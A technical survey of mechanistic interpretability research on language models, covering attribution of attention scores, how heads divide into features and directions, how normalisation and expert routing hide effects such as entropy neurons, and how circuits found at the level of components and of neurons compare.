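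The attention score is a sum of terms, each of which pairs a feature at the attending position with a feature at the attended position, such as "a name comes next" with "this is a name". The researcher can therefore list the terms by size and examine the largest.

The second calculation finds out which heads to ask about. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that passes through five attention blocks can go through any head or skip the block each time, which makes 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The part of an edge that runs through head $h$, from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$, is then

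$$f_s\, f_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\; a^{h}_{ij}$$

The head loading is large when the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. Because the method uses SAEs instead of transcoders, the edges through MLP blocks are not linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

### Why the model repeats "Sally"

One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge to this output from features for "Sally" where the name first appears, which shows only that the model copied the name.

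The head loadings traced that edge to a small set of heads, and the QK attributions showed two reasons why those heads attend to "Sally". One group of terms raises the attention score for any name. Another raises it specifically for the names of aunts and uncles, and matches a feature that is active on "Sally".

The loadings traced the information about aunts at "Sally" to other heads, which attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it and record that the last word was "Aunt". Their scores came mostly from features for first names at "Sally" paired with features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The two steps correspond to the previous token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small, but the matching here uses kinds of word as well as particular words.

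Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed it only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, so what those heads copied stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

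The researchers had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. This is probably because of the Hydra effect, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

A single score can also combine several independent reasons. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model had to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" matched features for "the word after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other, but the two pairs interacted little. The attention pattern alone would show one large weight on "Sue".

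### Opposites, multiple choice and bananas

In another example, the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and answers "grand" (large). The old graph, which held attention frozen, contained edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but did not show why the model reversed the meaning. A limited set of heads carried these edges, and features for "opposite" at the attending position helped determine where those heads attended. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model was much less likely to say "grand" and began to offer words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives at the attended position had a similar but weaker effect.

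For a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the old graph linked the letter "B" to the answer "B", again without showing why the model attended to that option. The heads that carry this edge respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. They tend to attend to such features in any context, and more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due. Experiments that weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C supported this mechanism. However, large SAE errors prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

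The clearest case for looking at separate heads is a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the answer, but the researchers could not tell from the features alone why they supported "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other. The difference was in the heads. What the researchers call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not fit. The two types copy different information from "banana", so the colour influences the answer by determining which heads attend.

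Changing the colour features from yellow to red in these heads' queries switched attention from one set to the other and changed the answer to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The researchers had expected the model to work out the correct colour or sum first and then compare it with the one given, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

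QK attribution is also incomplete, because it explains attention scores but not the weights that result from them. If "Mary" and "John" both gain 3.0 from being names, that doesn't explain why the head attends more to "Mary". The difference comes from whatever lowers the score for "John". The method computes such negative terms at every position, but a person has to find the important ones. Kamath and colleagues also left the influence of word position for later work.

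### The same heads on ordinary text

A head's role on one prompt may be only part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at heads of the same model across a broad sample of text. It re-examined the head that picks multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which that head was most active.

The head also seems to help when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or writes a dialogue between two speakers. The features differ between these tasks but follow a pattern. Features at the attending position indicate what kind of content is expected, and features at the attended position mark content of that kind. The head's key matrix maps many of the features at the attended position close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one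 general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples.

Another head clearly does several unrelated jobs. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. It also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. These cases form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. An account based on line breaks alone would be correct but describe only a third of the head's behaviours. The attention patterns and attributions suggested that the rule for years covered 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

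A third head shows why attention patterns alone can be hard to read. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that the strongest pair of features was Ivory Coast and Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

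This matches the head's behavior in controlled sentences. In 185 sentences that listed five cities, one of them in the wrong country, the country's name attended to the misplaced city more than to any of the correct ones 98% of the time. But many of the texts on which the head is most active do not fit this pattern, so the pattern explains only part of what the head does.

### Directions inside a head

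If one head can attend for several reasons, it makes sense to divide the head further. A standard way to divide a matrix is singular value decomposition, which writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of up to 64 simple parts (in GPT-2 small). Each part has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ for the attending position and a direction $v_k$ for the attended one. Leaving out the constant divisor again, the score becomes

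$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

Unlike an SAE, this requires no training, but it does not guarantee that the directions mean anything, because the decomposition depends only on the matrix and not on the text the model reads. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that the directions match features in a small model where the true features are visible, and proved that this should happen under a range of conditions. In real models they could test only one consequence of this match, that a few directions should account for most of an attention score, and the results agreed. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used the idea to trace features that heads pass to one another in the indirect object task.

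Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed it into a tracing method called ACC++. To explain why a head attends from one word to another, it works as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at the attending word as a sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks, plus the starting vector.
2. Split each of these outputs along the head's 64 directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
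3. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, including the effect of the softmax.
4. Remove the signals one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

The same steps apply to the attended word. Repeating them for every head that supplies a signal gives a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model. Because the third step uses the weight instead of the score, it accounts for competition between positions, which QK attribution does not. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits had 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor. Most signals used one of the 64 directions.

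Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 sentences of the Mary and John type in three models. The sentences used 15 wordings, each in two orders, ABBA ("Mary and John … John") and BABA ("John and Mary … John"). The researchers then grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither order nor wording explained the groups well. The groups became clearer as the description of the circuits became finer, from 156 components to 10,296 possible connections into later heads to 658,944 combinations of a connection and a direction.

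Coarser descriptions miss a difference in the signals that reach the name mover head 9.9. The head appears in the representative circuits for both name orders, ABBA and BABA, and copies the right name in both. But when the researchers added up the signals that reach it at the final "to", the totals for the two orders had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

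Automatically generated descriptions of the signals suggest a reason. In a BABA sentence, the correct name comes second in the opening pair. Four heads mark it as "second item in a parallel pair", head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends where the two match. In an ABBA sentence, the correct name comes first, so this signal would not pick it out, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure instead. Wang and colleagues had classed head 8.6 as an S-inhibition head, but they described those heads for both orders together.

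The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. One language model wrote them, and a second judged whether they fitted the text. Counting a signal as interpretable if its description did better than chance, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The difference between the two groups of circuits also needs further testing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from Pythia models and found that circuits for rare and common words had different connections but could be used interchangeably. They did not examine features inside components, so their result does not contradict the finding about head 9.9. Transferring head 9.9's signals from one kind of sentence to the other would show whether the model depends on the difference.

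The researchers also used ACC++ to examine how Gemma-2 2B answers a version of the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the last word, "is", an MLP block in layer 17 writes a signal that leads head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas" and retrieve "Austin". Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits for a similar question in Llama could not have included this step, because their scoring method kept attention patterns fixed. ACC++, in turn, can identify the MLP block that wrote a signal but does not trace what caused the block to write it.

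Other methods start from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare a query $q$ with keys $k^+$ that match it in one respect, such as category, and keys $k^-$ that do not, while holding everything else constant:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

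$\Delta C$ retains the part of the head's matching that depends on that respect, and its singular vectors give the directions involved. In small trained heads that used two features, swapping two words' keys along the directions for both features moved all the attention from one word to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, the method also located directions for categories in heads that pick out, for example, the fruits in a list.

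When the features together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, and the method no longer recovered how many dimensions each feature used. Lee and colleagues also warn that the model may not treat a feature defined by a person as a unit. For learned features, some evidence suggests that few pairs are important. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), most pairs of features hardly interacted in a head's QK circuit, and in one example a single pair was much stronger than all the others.

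### Is a head a natural unit?

Dividing heads further assumes that each job belongs to one head. A job could instead be spread over several heads, so that a single head contains parts of several jobs but not the whole of any one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters by taking apart its weights instead of its activations.

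The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It trains the pieces so that as few as possible are needed on any input, and so that removing the others barely changes the output, even when the most harmful combination is removed. The training does not refer to heads, so a piece of a query matrix can lie within one head or span all the heads in its layer.

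In the layer Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key piece spanned more than one head. One head would usually be called the previous token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous word. But one query piece and one key piece interacted strongly at short distances in several heads. When the researchers removed that query piece, attention to recent words dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to differ in most of the information they read from the previous word, although the researchers call the evidence for this weak.

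The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, again across most heads. So a head in this layer takes part in several behaviours, each of which involves several heads. A researcher who ablated only the previous token head would underestimate how much the layer attends to the previous word.

Some researchers call this attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for a layer that carries out more computations than it has heads, and say this may not happen in general. Luger and colleagues suspect that large models spread some behaviours over several heads but know of no confirmed example. They are looking for a behaviour that one can understand only by viewing several heads together. Previous-token attention would not qualify, because it is easy to recognise in one head.

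*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a further hint from a model trained on a narrow task. The attention weight that the model's second-layer heads put on the correct word levelled off at around 0.8 instead of reaching 1. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse, which suggests that the remaining 0.2 was useful in combination with other heads.

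A head that performs several functions is not by itself evidence of superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 directions, so it can keep its functions separate without relying on other heads. Luger and colleagues do not know whether their head, which handles years, long words and line breaks, does this.

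Several methods learn replacements for whole attention blocks, much as transcoders do for MLP blocks. Each feature they learn writes in a single direction. These features can separate the different jobs of one head, or combine a job that several heads share into one feature. But a head that copies whatever word it attends to writes in a different direction for each word, so these methods split copying into many features, even though it may be better understood as one behaviour.

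## What is missed when normalisation and routing steps cannot be observed?

Circuit diagrams usually show heads, neurons and the connections between them, but rarely normalisation or, in mixture-of-experts models, routing. Although both steps are small computations, they can allow one unit to change what many others contribute.

### How one unit can rescale all the others

The final normalisation factor is proportional to the length of the residual stream after the mean is subtracted. Suppose the stream at the final "to" has a length of 3 and points in a direction that favours "Mary". A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction the unembedding matrix ignores. The length becomes 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The model now divides by 5 instead of 3, so every logit shrinks to 60% of its former value, leaving out constant terms.

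A logit difference of 3.56 would fall to 2.14, making "Mary" 8.5 times as probable as "John" instead of 35 times. Yet the neuron's output does not directly promote or suppress either name, so a researcher who measures its direct effect on the logits with the normalisation factor held fixed will find an effect of zero.

The same rescaling distorts ablation experiments. Later units often make up for a unit that researchers remove, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some of this self-repair involves no other unit. Let $S$ be the final normalisation factor before an ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. If nothing except the normalisation can respond to the ablation, the right word's logit changes by

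$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated unit's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes the ratio $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the head seems to be worth less than half of what it contributes. A logit difference is less exposed to this error when the gap between the two words is small. With a gap of 3.56, the same ratio adds back only 0.07.

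The factor usually falls because a useful head tends to write in the same direction as other units that promote the same word, so removing its output shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel and no later unit can adjust its output. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, the factor fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, in 99% with mean ablation, and in all cases with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been promoting that word. Someone who did not track the factor could conclude that the head lowers that logit.

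Across many layers of several models, the change in normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because it covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and the researchers capped each token's often extreme share between 0 and 100%. They describe it as 30% of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. To limit self-repair through normalisation, they suggest either freezing the normalisation factor during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

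### Neurons that adjust confidence

Freezing the normalisation factor also hides the effect of neurons that work mainly by changing it. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last MLP block that have long output vectors but barely affect the relative logits. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that did nothing. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained that these "entropy neurons" regulate the model's confidence, mainly by changing the normalisation factor. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

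GPT-2's unembedding matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. When an entropy neuron fires more strongly, it lengthens the residual stream vector and shrinks all the logits together, as in the example above. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same word.

Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons, once letting the final normalisation factor change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's prediction loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

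One of these neurons, number 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, is active when a text repeats itself. The model is normally very confident during a repetition, because it can copy the next word from the first occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average during the first occurrence, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. They traced its activity to induction heads. Forcing one such head to attend only to the first token made the neuron much less active, and doing the same to two more heads brought its activity close to the level before the repetition. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

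A researcher could record a neuron's activation exactly and still dismiss the neuron if its important effect is on the normalisation factor. The factor is easy to compute from the final residual stream, so lack of access is rarely why researchers miss this effect. More often, they miss it because their method of analysis holds the factor constant.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. It found that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt in several models, and that ablating them significantly changes the generated text. This fits the role of neuron 2378 during repetition.

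*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often changes a model's confidence but leaves its entropy neurons largely the same. The study concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. However, it identified and compared them by their weights, which leaves open whether post-training changes how strongly they activate.

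### GPT-2 without normalisation

A more drastic way to find out what normalisation hides is to remove it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, extending a method that Heimersheim presented in 2024. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, which made the step linear, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. GPT-2 small's prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a version retrained for just as long with normalisation in place.

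They then compared two measures of how much each head in GPT-2 small directly contributes to the correct word's logit. The usual measure holds the normalisation factor fixed. The other subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the factor.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Average error of the fixed-factor estimate, relative to the average recomputed effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
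| Retrained with normalisation | 58% |
| Retrained without normalisation | 0% |

The zero follows mathematically, since there is no longer a factor to recompute. The 49% is more informative, because researchers often use the fixed-factor estimate to decide which heads matter.

Attribution patching, by contrast, was no more accurate without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues compared it with real patching of the residual stream on 480 sentences of the Mary and John type and found similar errors in both cases. Most of these errors must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, not from normalisation, which many researchers had blamed.

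The experiment also supports the account of entropy neurons. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest ones increased the prediction loss of the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although the researchers suspect that the neurons' lack of effect only partly explains this. GPT-2 XL without normalisation was so overconfident on a few unusual texts that its average loss on one dataset reached 130, while its median loss barely changed.

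These models are therefore imperfect substitutes for the originals. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500. A circuit found in the simpler model would need to be checked in the original.

### Why attribution methods freeze the factor

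RelP and attribution graphs, which score neurons and learned features, treat normalisation factors as constants. The earlier example shows why this is attractive. The stream has a part of length 3 that favours "Mary" and a part of length 4 from the neuron, so the normalised strength of "Mary" is 3/5 = 0.6. We can divide that 0.6 between the parts in two ways, both of which multiply each part by its gradient.

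| Part of the stream | Credit with the factor free to change | Credit with the factor frozen | Actual effect of the part, found by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 3, favours "Mary" | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Length 4, ignored by the unembedding | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0 | 0.6 | |

When the normalisation factor is free to change, the credits always sum to zero, because doubling the whole stream would leave the normalised vector unchanged. They therefore cannot add up to the output. Freezing the factor makes them add up exactly, but the neuron then gets no credit, even though it lowered the result by 0.4.

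These methods therefore miss almost all of an entropy neuron's effect by construction. An attribution graph gives it almost no edge to the logits, and RelP scores it near zero however strongly it fires. The same applies to a unit in an earlier layer that matters only because it weakens everything else the next block reads.

Testing the finished circuit in the original model, as Arora and colleagues did, gives some protection against missing units of this kind. A missing unit could lower the circuit's faithfulness score, though the score wouldn't identify the unit. Their circuits for subject-verb agreement were almost perfectly faithful, so such units probably matter little for choosing between "has" and "have". They are more likely to matter for how confident a model is. Repeating an ablation with the factor frozen and unfrozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did, finds the units that a frozen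 method misses.

### When the model chooses which MLPs to run

Many recent models replace each MLP block with a large set of smaller MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ its routing weight, which is zero for experts that do not run, the block's output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

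Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, runs eight of 256 experts in each such layer. A researcher who sees only $y$ cannot tell whether it changed because the same experts computed something different or because other experts ran.

Gradients also miss the effect of switching between experts. Suppose a router runs only the top-scoring expert, and two experts score 2.01 and 2.00. The first raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.5, and the second lowers it by 0.5. A patch in an earlier layer that shifts the scores by 0.02 can make the router run the second expert instead, which lowers the logit by 1.0. The gradient does not reflect this drop, because the same expert keeps running until the scores cross.

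In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced active experts with inactive ones in up to three layers and tried to predict the resulting change in the logit difference between two multiple-choice answers. Their baseline used gradients and second derivatives at five points along the path from the original experts to their replacements.

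| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when later layers could switch experts | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average error when later layers had to keep the same experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the average effect size that remained with experts kept | 91% | 93% |

Switching in later layers therefore accounts for nearly all of the prediction error but changes the average size of the effects by less than a tenth. Using 20 points instead of five barely helped. Xu and colleagues then estimated the effect of the switches from the router's scores and the outputs of experts that had not run. When they used these estimates to choose the five most influential of 32 expert combinations, they found 79% of the true top five in Qwen, up from 63% with the baseline. The gain in Gemma, from 78% to 83%, was about as large as its standard error. For now the method takes more computation than running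 the edited models, so it is mainly useful for finding where gradient estimates go wrong.

Integrated gradients has a related problem. Its scores for the input words should add up to the total change in the output as the input moves from blank to real. Nguyen (2026) tested this on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. With 200 steps, the scores missed the total by a median of 47% when the router chose experts afresh at each step, and by 17% when it kept the experts chosen for the real input. The scores from fresh routing may still rank the inputs usefully, since their rankings beat random ones on 91% of the predicted words when Nguyen deleted the highest-ranked inputs.

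Keeping the experts fixed has the same drawback as freezing attention. The calculation becomes more accurate, but it can no longer show which inputs caused the router to choose those experts.

### Experts or neurons?

Researchers disagree about whether a whole expert is a sensible unit of analysis. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that it is. They compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones by measuring how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. The best neurons inside experts did better than the best neurons in ordinary models, especially when the mixture-of-experts model runs a small fraction of its experts.

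Some of this advantage may come from the router, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Some may also come from the large number of neurons in these models, because they searched every expert in every layer for the best one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar advantage on two-word phrases. Single neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 picked out the right phrase 20% of the time, compared with almost never in ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also point to the larger number of neurons as a possible explanation.

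Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe hundreds of experts. Many had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They found the texts on which an expert matters by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector, because an expert can be selected and still output almost nothing. Given an expert's description, a second language model could usually recognise new texts on which that expert was active.

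Their test of whether the experts promote the expected words is weaker. In OLMoE, the described expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected it. The descriptions are also based on each expert's 20 strongest texts and may leave out other things the expert does.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models. They scored neuron $i$ of expert $e$ on a set of texts by

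$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p^e_t\, a^e_{i,t}\big)^2}\;\lVert w^{\text{out}}_i \rVert$$

where $p^e_t$ is the expert's routing weight at token $t$ and $a^e_{i,t}$ the neuron's activation. The routing weight matters because a neuron with an activation of 4 in an expert weighted 0.1 contributes less than an equally long neuron with an activation of 1 in an expert weighted 0.5.

For each subject, such as medicine or code, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different subjects shared 15–24%. The same-subject overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the choice of experts alone would produce, so the samples agreed on particular neurons as well as on experts.

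The neurons specific to one subject were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. Routers tend to send medical text to experts with many medical neurons, but few experts contain only medical neurons.

Experts and neurons also gave different pictures of training. Between successive pre-training checkpoints, the ranking of experts by importance looked fairly stable, while the neurons inside them were still being reordered. A researcher who tracked only experts would have concluded that specialisation had settled earlier than it had. Some of this difference is expected, because totals usually fluctuate less than their parts. In post-training, even the neuron rankings barely changed, with correlations above 0.99.

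Even a complete record of the router's choices does not show whether they were good. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) made four models use other sets of experts that required the same amount of computation, and compared how probable each set made the next word of a correct solution. The router's preferences matched what worked where the model was confident, but not at uncertain points in hard reasoning, where some unselected sets worked better. The researchers attribute this to training, which scores only the experts that run and so gives the router no direct information about the alternatives. However, trying many sets and keeping the best will find some improvements by luck, so the router may not have had enough information to choose them.

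## Do coarse and fine circuits for the same task agree?

Li and Subramani are among the few researchers who have applied the same method to the same prompts and models at two levels of granularity, and they got nearly opposite results at the two levels. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks changed little between examples of a task, but they also differed little between tasks. With single neurons as the units, most tasks had their own circuit, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

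The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, the researchers found circuits on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others. Each model has roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many MLP neurons (hidden units, not output coordinates) as components. The neuron circuits contain no attention heads.

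### How EAP-IG scores a unit

Li and Subramani estimated each unit's effect instead of patching it. Their main method was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The original version scores connections, but the same idea works for single units:

1. Run the original prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$ with a different answer. Record how much the unit's value $a_c$ differs between them.
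2. Blend the starting vectors of the two prompts, $z$ and $z'$, in several proportions. With five steps, the blends contain 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the original.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the output measure $L$ with respect to the unit's value. Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the correct answer as $L$.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference from the first step.

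$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Averaging over several blends corrects for saturation and also allows KL divergence to be used as the output measure. Ordinary attribution patching would give every unit a score of zero with this measure, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the slope is zero.

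Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching on connections. The difference was largest on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where the older method missed an essential connection from the starting vectors to the first MLP block. On the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

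EAP-IG also has a theoretical flaw that can make it underestimate a unit's contribution. In an invented example, a unit's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the blending and then stays at 1. The output rises by 2 as the value goes from 0 to 1, and raising the value further would have no effect. The unit's true contribution is 2, but with two steps, EAP-IG averages slopes of 2 and 0, multiplies by the value's total change of 1, and gets 1. It would therefore rank this unit below a less important one with a steady contribution of 1.5.

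Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each slope by the change in the unit during that step, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. They prove that this ranks contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG's rule does not always do so. When they drew a new sample of prompts, their method's circuits were also at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

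### Measuring consistency and specificity

For each example $i$, Li and Subramani defined the circuit $C_i$ as the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. They also tried other percentages, but the results below use 10% and 50% unless stated otherwise.

Reuse measures consistency. It is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

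$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity measures whether the task circuit matters more than a random set of units of the same size and kind. If $\text{acc}(S)$ is the model's accuracy after ablating $S$, $R$ is the random set and $\varnothing$ means that nothing is ablated, then

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

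The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the circuits of other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks,

$$\text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points. A gap of zero means a task's own circuit is no more important to it than another task's circuit.

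### Stable but shared, or specific but unstable

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Average specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
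| Average specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The main experiments used zero ablation, which can damage a model simply by setting units to values they never normally take. For the mean-ablation rows, Li and Subramani instead replaced each unit's value with its average over the altered prompts. The contrast between components and neurons remained, which rules out this damage as the main explanation for it.

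The indirect object task is an exception at the neuron level, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Attention heads perform much of the computation for this task, at least in GPT-2 small, and the neuron circuits don't include them. Ablating the Boolean task's circuits had little effect on accuracy at either level, but some of the models were not much better than chance on that task before ablation.

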